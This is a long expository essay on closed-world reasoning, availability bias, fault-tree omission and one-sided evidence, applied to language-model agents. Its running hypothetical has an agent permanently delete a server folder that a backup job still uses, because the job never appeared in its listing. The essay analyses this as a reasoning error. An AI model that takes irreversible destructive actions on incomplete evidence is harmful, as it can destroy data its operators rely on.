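# "What You See Is All There Is", Availability Bias and Closed-World Reasoning in Language-Model Agents

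## The closed-world assumption and the two human biases compared with it

People often reach confident judgments from the information in front of them and make too little allowance for information they lack. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this tendency "what you see is all there is" (WYSIATI). A similar-looking error occurs in language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. They sometimes act as though facts they have not observed did not exist or had their usual values. The strictest form of this reasoning has an older name in computer science, the closed-world assumption. It treats a statement as false unless the record contains or implies it.

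Suppose someone asks an agent to free disk space on a company server. The agent lists the contents of a folder, sees three files that nobody has changed for two years, and plans to delete the folder. A backup job still reads from that folder every night, but the listing doesn't show this. The agent has inferred that the folder has no use because it saw no sign of one. Whether that inference is sound depends on whether the listing could have shown such a use.

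### When a missing entry means no

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, formally stated the closed-world assumption for programs that answer questions from a database. In one of his examples, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects, so someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse can safely conclude that the flight does not connect them.

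Without this step, a database would be close to useless for negative questions. Reiter gives the example of a toy database with four teachers, three students and four entries for who teaches whom. If a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, strict logic returns no names, because no entry rules out teachers c and d teaching B. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d, as anyone would expect. The database could instead store the eight negative facts as well, but in most real domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

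Reiter stated that leaving negative facts out of the record presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the record keeper did not know whether teacher a taught student C, a missing entry would no longer mean that a did not teach C.

The closed-world assumption can produce contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose the agent reads a note that the backup job uses either this folder or the one next to it. The agent cannot prove that the job uses this folder, so by the closed-world rule it concludes that the job does not. By the same reasoning, it concludes that the job does not use the neighbouring folder, and the two conclusions together contradict the note. Reiter proved that no such contradiction arises in consistent Horn databases, in which no clause offers a choice between two positive facts. Notes left on a server can contain such choices, so this guarantee does not extend to them.

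### What an agent sees of its environment

An agent's position is rarely that of someone reading a timetable. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, describe the loop in which an agent works. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ, which covers every file, setting and running program. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ. The environment moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and returns an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, such as the text that a command prints. The agent then chooses its next action from the history of what it has done and received so far:

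*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The state itself does not appear in that history. An observation depends on the state but usually reveals little of it. For example, a command that lists a folder prints file names and perhaps dates and sizes, but not which programs read the files. The hidden state is the set of facts about the environment, such as the backup job, that affect what an action does but that the agent has not observed.

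Some hidden state exists before the agent starts, but the agent can also create it. In an example from Long and colleagues, deleting a file called report.txt changes the state but may print nothing informative, and the change shows only when a later attempt to read the file returns an error. Rereading earlier observations may not help, because none of them recorded the change.

Long and colleagues designed a simulator in which one language model plays the environment while another acts in it. The simulator keeps a list of facts about the current session and is designed to treat a missing entry as unknown. This is the open-world rule, the opposite of the closed-world rule that suits an airline. This design choice is not evidence that agents follow the open-world rule when they act.

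### WYSIATI and availability

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the phrase "what you see is all there is". According to the book, fast, intuitive thinking builds the most coherent story it can from the information at hand, and people's confidence depends on how coherent that story is. Missing information does not make the story less coherent, so it does little to lower confidence. Having few facts can even make a coherent story easier to build.

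The phrase is a label for several findings that psychologists established separately. You On AI Encyclopedia's *What You See Is All There Is* lists overconfidence, framing effects (different wordings of the same facts lead to different judgments) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common a category is) among the biases that Kahneman grouped under it. In one of his best-known questions, people read about Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and judge whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most rely on the description, which doesn't mention that the United States has more than twenty male farmers for each male librarian. Kahneman explains this result by saying that people judge Steve by his resemblance to a stereotype. So WYSIATI describes what this result has in common with the others, but the mechanism behind each may differ. A claim that a language model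 "has WYSIATI" therefore needs to specify which of the findings the model reproduces.

Availability is narrower and more sharply defined. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability by how easily instances or associations come to mind. For example, someone might judge the divorce rate in a town by recalling divorces among acquaintances. Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a generally valid cue, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency affects recall. For instance, people can overestimate how many words start with a given letter relative to how many have it in third place, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Kahneman later noticed that he believed adultery was more common among politicians than among doctors or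 lawyers. He realised that journalists report politicians' affairs far more often, which would create that impression whatever the true rates were.

The two biases may have parallels in language models, though this is only a hypothesis. A model's output depends on its context (the instructions, the tool results and its own earlier steps) and on what training has left in its parameters. WYSIATI would correspond to errors about what the context lacks, and availability to errors that follow from what was frequent in the training text, including things that people write about more often than they happen.

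In the case of the folder, the context contains three old files and doesn't mention backups. Training may also have supplied many examples of people clearing out stale folders without incident, since uneventful and disastrous clean-ups may not be written about at the same rate. Either could lead the agent to delete the files. If the context is the cause, adding the line "scheduled jobs not checked" should change the agent's plan. If training is the cause, two agents with equally uninformative contexts should err differently depending on how common the relevant hazard is in text. An experiment must vary both the context and how common the hazard is in text to separate the two explanations.

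Neither human bias is quite the same as the closed-world assumption, which is a rule for concluding that there is no job when the record does not show one. A person affected by WYSIATI may never reach that conclusion, because the question of whether there is a job does not occur to them. The two look the same from the outside because the folder is removed in both cases.

### Three ways to mishandle an unseen fact

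"Ignoring what is missing" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different test. One is treating the unseen as absent, by giving an unobserved factor zero probability. The agent that deletes the folder because no job appeared in the listing makes this error if its plan doesn't allow for an unlisted job.

Another is default fill-in, in which the agent replaces an unobserved fact with its typical value and then treats that value as if it had been observed. Suppose the agent does allow for a backup job. Backup jobs usually run at night, so it assumes this one does too and deletes the folder at noon, planning to restore a copy by evening. If this job runs every hour, the plan fails, even though the agent never assumed that the job was absent.

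People constantly fill in missing information with defaults. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied recorded conversations about geography and built some of the strategies they found into SCHOLAR, a tutoring program. To estimate how warm a place is, people start from its latitude and assume normal values for everything else, such as altitude and ocean temperature, even though altitude can change the temperature about as much as latitude can. Collins and colleagues argue that people do this because altitude has an obvious default, close to zero, while latitude has none. The method overestimates the temperature on the coast of Peru, which is near the equator, because a cold current makes the ocean there colder than normal.

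A default assumption does no harm as long as whoever uses it remembers that it is only a default. One speaker in the study, when asked how many piano tuners New York has, scaled up from the three or four he knew of in New Haven and reached 70, then settled on "50 or 60". The correction suggests that he knew the simple scaling was doubtful. Long and colleagues build a related safeguard into their simulator, which can use recordings of past sessions as a guide to how a terminal displays a file, but not as evidence that the same file exists in the present session.

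The remaining error is undiscounted confidence, which is confidence that does not fall when relevant information is known to be missing. For example, the agent may be 95 per cent sure that the folder is safe to delete while it expects to read the server's job schedule. It then tries to read the schedule and gets a "permission denied" message, which shows that relevant information is missing. If it is still 95 per cent sure, it has made this error. It can do so without making either of the other errors. The agent may accept that a job is possible and assume nothing about when it runs, but still not adjust its confidence for the failed check.

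### How much silence should count

To call any of this an error, one needs a standard for what an agent ought to conclude from seeing nothing. Probability theory supplies one. Let *p* be the probability, before any look, that some factor is present, for instance that a job uses the folder. Let *d* be the probability that the looks taken so far would have revealed the factor if it were present. Assume also that the looks never show a job that isn't there. If the agent has seen nothing, the probability that the factor is present all the same is

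*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that the job exists and the looks missed it, and the denominator is the total chance of seeing nothing. The formula is a special case, with the false-alarm rate set to zero, of the one that Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) use in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* for drug tests that find no toxic effect.

Counting gives the same answer. If 20 of 100 folders like this one are in use by some job, *p* is 0.2. Looking with *d* = 0.9 will reveal that 18 of the 20 are in use. Nothing turns up for the other 82 folders, but 2 of them, or about 0.02, are in use. The table shows this case and two with weaker looks, using values of *d* chosen for illustration.

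| What the agent has done | *d* | Probability that a job uses the folder | Closed-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nearly all the job schedules on the server | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Read a small part of the schedules | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Listed the folder | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The closed-world answer is always zero. For a factor that was possible to begin with, zero is correct only when *d* equals 1, as with the airline that records every flight. The assumption is therefore one extreme of a scale, and an agent that applies it everywhere behaves as if every observation it made were a complete record.

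The value of *d* depends on the kind of look. Listing the folder ten times leaves *d* at zero, because a listing never shows which programs read the files. But a job that wrote to the folder every night would leave fresh dates on the files, so old dates in the same listing are strong evidence against such a job, though not against one that only reads. Seeing nothing can therefore be good evidence about one unseen factor and no evidence about another.

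Even when the agent's probability estimate is correct, the right action also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A 2 per cent chance of breaking the backups may be acceptable if the agent moves the folder somewhere recoverable, but unacceptable if it deletes the folder permanently.

### "I would have heard"

People sometimes reason well from missing information. Collins and colleagues distinguish closed worlds, where someone knows the full set of objects and relations, from open ones. If a catalogue of the rocks brought back from the Moon lists no basalt, "no" is a sensible answer to whether there was any, but "I don't know" is the better answer about volcanoes in the United States when a store of facts about the country lists none. Whether a world is closed depends on what each person knows about it. Most adult Americans have heard the names of the states often enough to be sure that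 Moldavia is not one of them, but they could not rule out a small American town of that name.

People still draw negative conclusions in open worlds, sometimes by what Collins and colleagues call the lack-of-knowledge inference. A person who cannot recall a fact reasons that it would have come to mind if it were true, and treats the failure to recall it as evidence that it is false. The strength of the inference depends on how much the person knows about the subject and how important the fact would be. One speaker, asked whether South America had oil outside Venezuela, replied "not particularly" and added that only Venezuela was making money from it. Collins and colleagues suggest that he knew at least a little about the other countries and assumed he would have known about any oil there. He was wrong, because other South American countries were making money from oil, though in smaller amounts.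 His hedge was appropriate, since on his evidence *d* was well below 1.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people adjust this inference as they should. Fourteen undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling, and participants rated how likely it was that she had also seen a robin. In the versions relevant here, she does not remember seeing a robin, and participants rated how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten.

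Adding the failure to remember lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The average was −0.10, close to neutral, when the person who failed to remember was a novice, and −1.46 when that person was an expert. For memorable items such as a robin, the average fell from 2.39 to −0.97, while for less memorable ones such as a wren it fell only from 0.12 to −0.59. The formula predicts this pattern if expertise and memorability both raise *d*.

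Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge their own expertise from how much else they can recall. If so, failing to remember a robin should be stronger evidence against it for a person who remembers five other birds than for one who remembers two. A second experiment found the opposite. Forgetting lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when the person remembered two items and by only 0.63 when the person remembered five. Part of the reason may be that the longer list drew attention to the items themselves, and so made another item of the same kind seem likely. Gentner and Collins also thought that the scenarios, which no longer described anyone as an expert or a novice, may have failed to get readers thinking about the person's knowledge. People seem to use *d* when a description gives it to them, but this experiment gives little evidence that they can infer it from the amount of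 material in view. An agent with a long and detailed context faces a similar problem, because the length of the context doesn't show how much of the environment it covers.

Gentner and Collins connect the lack-of-knowledge inference with availability. In both, people treat the success or failure of a memory search as evidence about the world, and assume that memory stores positive facts more readily than negative ones. The inference is therefore only as reliable as the person's sense of what they would have remembered.

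Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that such arguments can be legitimate, although philosophers have long listed them among the fallacies. They considered the textbook examples weak arguments of a legitimate kind. A standard one is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't", which is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost, and because ghosts are improbable to start with. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has the same general form and can be strong after enough good trials. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, people were more convinced by 50 studies than by one, and took account of how strongly a character in the dialogue had already believed the conclusion.

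Hahn and colleagues found the same pattern with 73 participants when they varied the quality of the evidence instead of its amount. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from a reliable source received an average rating of 5.58, and arguments from an unreliable source 3.21. Prior belief had a much smaller effect, with averages of 4.47 and 4.32.

They also considered records that are only partly complete. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but the conclusion becomes safer as more people reply, and it follows once everyone has. In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments from a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive, and the weight they gave to the absence of information varied from one record to another. With the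 library catalogue, they were more willing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.16) than to infer that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0), presumably because they expected a catalogue to flag the exceptions. Participants in these studies rated how convincing an argument seemed and never gave a probability that could be checked against the formula. The results therefore support the claim that people's judgments move in the right direction, but not that they move by the right amount.

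## Missing causes in the fault-tree experiment

An experiment from the 1970s gives a rough measure of how much people adjust for causes missing from a list. Participants divided 100 failures among the listed causes, and the researchers could measure the adjustment because they knew which causes they had removed.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a kind of diagram that engineers draw to work out how a system might fail. A fault tree has the failure at the top and the broad causes that could produce it below, each divided into more specific causes. Engineers also draw these trees for hazards too new to have accident statistics, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. Someone then has to judge which causes to include, and any cause that person omits is missing for everyone who later uses the tree.

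### A car that fails to start

The experiment's full fault tree divided the reasons "a car fails to start" into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The instructions told every group that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

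Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages. One pruned tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the full tree had put 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 per cent of failures under those three, and 7.8 per cent under "all other problems". Pruning changes where a cause belongs in the diagram but not how often it stops a car, so in the pruned tree the last branch should have received all four shares:

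19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8 per cent

The students who saw the tree with missing branches assigned 14.0 per cent to "all other problems". The missing branches had accounted for 39.0 percentage points, but only 6.2 of these went to "all other problems". The rest went to the branches still shown. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent.

Someone who forgot the three missing branches altogether and scaled up the other four shares until they added to 100 would give the battery 43.2 per cent and "all other problems" 12.8 per cent. The students' answers were almost exactly the same. The table repeats the calculation for the other pruned tree and for a group of mechanics. All figures are percentages of starting failures assigned to "all other problems".

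| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Full tree | Pruned tree | Share it should have received | Share if the missing branches are forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 12.8 |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 16.7 |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 9.7 |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues described them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the averages suggest a bigger difference. The mechanics assigned about 41 per cent of the missing share to the last branch, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same pruned tree. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 judged the pruned one.

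The share that the last branch "should have received" is based on estimates by people who saw the full tree, not on repair records. The experiment therefore shows that two descriptions of the same problem produced incompatible answers, but not which answer was more accurate. The full tree may itself have led people to overestimate the shares of its named branches.

A second study replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely, which matters more for decisions than how they divided the failures among causes.

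Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the trees without removing anything. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, but showing one branch as two made its causes seem more important. The perceived importance of those causes therefore depended partly on how many branches the person drawing the tree divided them into.

### Forgetting, misfiling or trusting the list

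The students may have had a better reason for their answers than forgetfulness. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

According to the availability explanation, people judge the last branch by the causes that come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. A heading such as "ignition system" prompts people to think of spark plugs, which they may never think of without it. The explanation therefore predicts that people asked to list causes themselves will list too few from the missing branches.

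Ambiguous categories could produce the same numbers even if nobody forgot a cause, because some causes fit under more than one heading. People might count a loose cable between the battery and the starter motor as a starting problem when that branch is present and as a battery problem when it is not. If so, the missing branch's share moves to a visible branch because people have filed the cause there, and people asked to sort causes into categories should disagree about where some of them go.

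The credibility explanation is the most charitable to the participants. They may have assumed that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and would have listed every major cause, leaving only minor ones for the end. It would then be reasonable to give "all other problems" a low share, just as a traveller with a complete timetable can reasonably conclude that an unlisted train doesn't run. If this explanation is right, people should assign more to the last branch when the cover story gives them less reason to trust the tree.

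Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed how people generated and categorised causes. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatened such estimates, and that any ambiguity the tree's designer could not eliminate added to the problem. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall, which weakens the defence that people were reasonably trusting an expert's list.

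Availability can affect a judgment through the causes people recall or through how easy it felt to recall them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) separated these effects by having people generate different numbers of reasons for a failure. Those who generated more reasons gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They found the longer task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were uncommon. In further experiments, people who knew relatively little about the subject relied on ease, so asking a novice to think of more causes can make the estimate worse. More knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled. They also made a smaller pruning error, though their knowledge did not remove it.

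### Support theory

Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because naming a possibility also adds to its weight when people already know about it. Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around this effect. In *Support Theory* (1994) a judged probability belongs to a description of an event, which they call a hypothesis, and two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each hypothesis has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. The judged probability of hypothesis *H* against its alternative *A* is

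*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

The theory's central assumption is that unpacking a hypothesis, by listing the specific possibilities it contains, generally increases its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident" but tends to seem more probable. Under the formula, unpacking *H* therefore raises the probability of *H*, and unpacking *A* lowers it.

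A pruned fault tree packs several named causes back into "all other problems". To see how much support they lose, take the shares from the full tree as measures of support, and let *w* be the fraction that the missing causes keep once they have no heading of their own. For the first pruned tree,

(7.8 + 39.0*w*) / (7.8 + 39.0*w* + 53.3) = 0.14

where 53.3 is the combined share of the three branches still named. The solution is *w* ≈ 0.02, so the missing causes kept about 2 per cent of their support. The same calculation gives about 7 per cent for the other pruned tree and 24 per cent for the mechanics. Someone who fully allowed for the missing causes would have a *w* of 1. These are rough values, since they compare averages from separate groups, but all three are far below 1.

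Doctors make the same error with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100 per cent probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" received an average of 50 per cent on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent on the long list. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 per cent.

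A second case suggests that the long list probably did more than remind doctors of diseases they had overlooked. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others: death in hospital, death later within a year, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. No physician could have forgotten that a patient may live or die. Exactly one of the outcomes must happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, a total of 164.

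Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overrate any outcome they are asked about. Half of the medical students in the study judged the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die during it. Their average answers were 78 and 21 per cent, which add to 99, close to the 100 that support theory predicts for two opposite hypotheses. The overrating appears when one specific possibility competes with several that the question leaves unnamed.

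Unpacking also changed what medical students recommended. They read about a woman with fever, headache and a long history of lupus, a disease of the immune system. When the description named sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32 per cent did.

Random error may also explain some of these results. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that people follow probability theory but their judgments contain noise. If someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with probability *e*, their average estimate for an event with true probability *P* is (1 − 2*e*)*P* + *e*, which is closer to one half than *P* is. Estimates for two opposite outcomes add to 1 because the errors cancel, but estimates for four outcomes add to 1 + 2*e*. Noise can therefore produce both the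 sum of 99 and the sum of 164, although the second requires people to misread about a third of all cases (*e* = 0.32).

Noise explains the fault-tree result less well. It pulls the estimates for the four branches towards one another, and in the extreme case makes them all 25 per cent. If the last branch should have received 46.8 per cent, noise of this kind could not bring it below 25, but the students gave it 14.0 per cent.

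Support theory's formula requires the judged probabilities of two opposite hypotheses to add to exactly 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that these judgments sometimes added to more than 100 and sometimes to less. The formula therefore needs amending, but the error in the fault-tree experiment remains whichever version is right.

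### Unpacking in language models

A brief search found no study that gives language models full and pruned fault trees, and none that tests whether unpacking a hypothesis raises the probability models assign to it. Whether models make this error is therefore an open question, though the experiment would take few resources.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the closest recent work, compared the numbers that 19 models and people attach to expressions of probability. For four pairs of opposites, it also measured the gap between 100 and the sum of the two numbers, which is zero if a model puts "unlikely" at 20 and "likely" at 80. The paper relates nonzero gaps to the unpacking research but notes that the mechanism differs. The difference is large, because a model can give "likely" and "unlikely" numbers that don't add to 100 without judging any event, and because support theory predicts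 that opposites do add to 100.

An older study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), did ask models about events. Their probabilities broke the rules of probability theory in ways that resembled human judgments. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability and least for those near 0 or 1, as one would expect from a judge who estimates from a few samples. If current models behave the same way, a test of unpacking would have to separate the effect of naming causes from noise.

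A pruned tree could do this, because noise alone should not push a large last branch below an even share. The test would need failures less familiar than a car that won't start, because the original experiment may be in a model's training data. It should also ask the model to list causes in a separate step. A model that lists the ignition system when asked, but still gives "all other problems" 14 per cent, has the relevant knowledge but is not using it in its estimate.

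### An agent's list of possible failures

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and first lists what could go wrong: a mistyped path, a program that has a file open, and a folder that someone still edits. It puts the combined probability of these at 3 per cent, then adds an entry for "other causes". If it gives that entry 14 per cent of all failures, as the students did, the total risk is 3 / 0.86, or about 3.5 per cent. If the correct share is 46.8 per cent, the total is 3 / 0.532, or about 5.6 per cent. An agent that may act only when the risk is below 5 per cent would go ahead in the first case and stop in the second, even though its estimate for the three named causes is the same.

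An "other" entry is therefore weak evidence that an agent has allowed for hidden state. The students had such an entry and instructions explaining why it was there, but they still divided the failures almost as though the missing branches did not exist.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The agent would do this by replacing "other causes" with entries such as scheduled jobs, links from other folders and programs on other machines. This should help when the entries are real possibilities the agent had overlooked. But a longer list does not necessarily make the total more accurate. Splitting a cause in two can inflate its estimated probability, and the physicians in Tel Aviv overestimated all four outcomes compared with published frequencies.

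Records of earlier failures are a better basis for the size of the last entry, "other causes". If an operator has kept the lists an agent wrote before 50 actions that later failed, and 20 of those lists omitted the actual cause, then "other causes" should start at about 40 per cent for similar actions. This estimate doesn't depend on how many causes the agent can think of.

A list can include every cause and still omit a connection between them. A reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their control cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five. Similarly, an agent may rely on an undo function and a backup copy, and multiply their small probabilities of failure to conclude that losing both is very unlikely. But if both are on the same disk, one disk failure destroys both.

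## Confidence from one-sided evidence

In the fault-tree experiment, participants knew that their list was probably incomplete but didn't know what was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, studied a more obvious gap. Their participants read one side's arguments in a legal dispute, knowing that the other side had arguments too, then predicted how a jury had voted and said how sure they were.

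### Predicting a jury's vote

About 140 students at San Jose State University took part in the first experiment. They read about two civil, two criminal and two child custody cases, all based on real ones. Each case had a paragraph of background and a short set of arguments for each side. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor and the manager called the police. His side argued that the store had allowed such talks for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract let the manager restrict the talks. The arguments added no facts to the background, and a reader of one side could largely guess the other side's arguments.

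Thirty-four of the students served as jurors, reading both sides and voting individually, without discussion. The other students read only the background for two cases, the background and the plaintiff's arguments for two, and the background and the defendant's arguments for two. (The "plaintiff" was the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases.) The instructions repeatedly told these students that the jurors had seen more than they had.

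Everyone, including the jurors, predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they felt 90 per cent confident contained the true number. A narrower range indicates more confidence. The table gives the averages in votes out of 20, with the paper's error proportions converted to votes.

| What participants read | Prediction | Average error, with sign | Average error, ignoring sign | Width of 90% range |
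|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | +0.6 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | +2.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | −0.2 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | +1.8 | 3.6 | 11.1 |

Predictions leaned towards whichever side the participant had read, by 2.8 votes between the two one-sided conditions. Probability theory explains why this is suspicious. Let *V* be the number of votes for the plaintiff and *A* the arguments that the plaintiff's lawyer turns out to make. Averaged over all the arguments the lawyer might make, the prediction after reading them should equal the prediction before:

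E[ E(*V* | *A*) ] = E(*V*)

A reader who knows that a lawyer is about to argue for the plaintiff should already expect some decent arguments. Only arguments that are better or worse than expected should change the prediction, and over many cases these changes should cancel out. In the experiment, the plaintiff's arguments raised the average prediction by 2.0 votes from the background level, and the defendant's lowered it by 0.8. With only six cases, these shifts don't prove that readers made an error, because both sides' arguments may have been better than readers expected.

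The effect on confidence was small. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes for participants who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, a difference of about 6 per cent. Every group gave ranges that covered about half the scale, so nobody was close to certain. The direction of the difference is surprising. People who lack half the arguments have an additional reason to be unsure, so they should have given wider ranges, though the experiment doesn't show how much wider.

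Participants who read only the defendant's side were as accurate as those who read both sides, and their average prediction was the closest of all to the actual vote. The fully informed participants overestimated the plaintiff's support by 1.8 votes. Brenner and colleagues call the defendant-only predictions biased by comparison with the informed predictions, not the actual vote. The 2.8-vote gap between the two groups that read only one side is the firmer result because it does not depend on which baseline is used.

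The gap ranged from 0.5 to 5.9 votes across cases. It tended to be largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, although this pattern too is based on only six cases.

The jurors in the first experiment had voted before they predicted, so the second experiment tested whether voting had affected their ranges. Fifty-four Stanford students read both sides of every case, and only half of them voted first. The ranges averaged 8.8 votes in both groups, so voting does not explain the earlier difference. These ranges were 2.3 votes narrower than those of the San Jose jurors, who had read the same material. Range width therefore seems to depend heavily on who is answering, and an effect of 0.7 votes can be interpreted only when the groups come from the same pool.

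In the third experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two of the civil cases for nearly four minutes a side. The average prediction was 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's side only, 7.7 after the defendant's side only and 9.9 after both. The gap of 4.9 votes between the one-sided predictions is larger than in the first experiment, partly because of the choice of cases, as the same two had produced an average gap of 3.6 votes when presented in writing. The ranges again differed by 0.7 votes (7.9 against 8.6). One-sided predictions were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

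### Rating the side that is missing

The fourth experiment tested a simple form of debiasing. All 149 participants, again Stanford students, read one side of each of two cases. Before predicting the vote, half of them also rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be compared with the ones they had just read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger".

The average gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. The question gave participants no information about the case, so they must have already had what they needed to make a more moderate prediction but not used it. On average, they rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read (2.8 on a scale where 3 meant equal). Brenner and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from failing to consider the other side,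 and less from judging it to be weak.

Participants also seemed to understand that missing information should lower confidence. Of those who had answered the extra question, 60 per cent said after predicting that they would have been more confident if they had seen both sides' arguments, 15 per cent said equally confident and 25 per cent said less. In the earlier experiments, people who had read both sides were slightly less confident than those who had read only one. Understanding the principle is therefore not enough to make people lower their confidence.

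The experiment had no fully informed group, and the paper reports neither accuracy nor ranges for it. The results show that the question made the two sets of predictions more alike, but not that it made the predictions more accurate or made people less sure of them. There is some reason to doubt that it improved accuracy. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflicts between partners, cites 25 experiments in which asking another person for their perspective improved accuracy about that person, while instructions to imagine it did not. Rating the strength of an argument is a different task from imagining someone's thoughts, but both require a person to produce the missing information alone. Brenner and colleagues suggested that writing out the other side's specific arguments might reduce the bias further, but did not test this.

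### When nobody mentions a gap

Outside experiments, people often hear one side of a story without being told that another exists. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) recreated this in *The illusion of information adequacy* with 1,261 American adults online. Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. The control group's article contained three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only the three arguments for one side.

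The missing arguments greatly affected people's decisions. In the control group, 55 per cent recommended merging, as did about 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for it and 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments against. Yet people who read only one side rated their information as no less adequate than the control group rated theirs. They also considered themselves just as competent to decide, and most expected a majority of other people to agree with them.

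The equal ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The adequacy scale combined five questions, which asked whether there was enough information and whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. Half an article can be as relevant and believable as the whole, so a reader could notice that it had too little information and still give it a good overall score.

People who read only half the arguments were also more confident that their recommendation was the smartest choice, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 in the control group. When some of them read the remaining arguments, their confidence fell to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had not listed these comparisons among their predictions in advance and call them exploratory.

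One of Gehlbach and colleagues' advance predictions failed. They had expected that people who later read the missing arguments would still favour their original choice more than the control group did. About two thirds of these people did keep their first recommendation, but enough changed their minds that the final recommendations of these groups, taken together, were indistinguishable from the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people changed their minds easily because the school was fictitious and nobody had a prior opinion about it.

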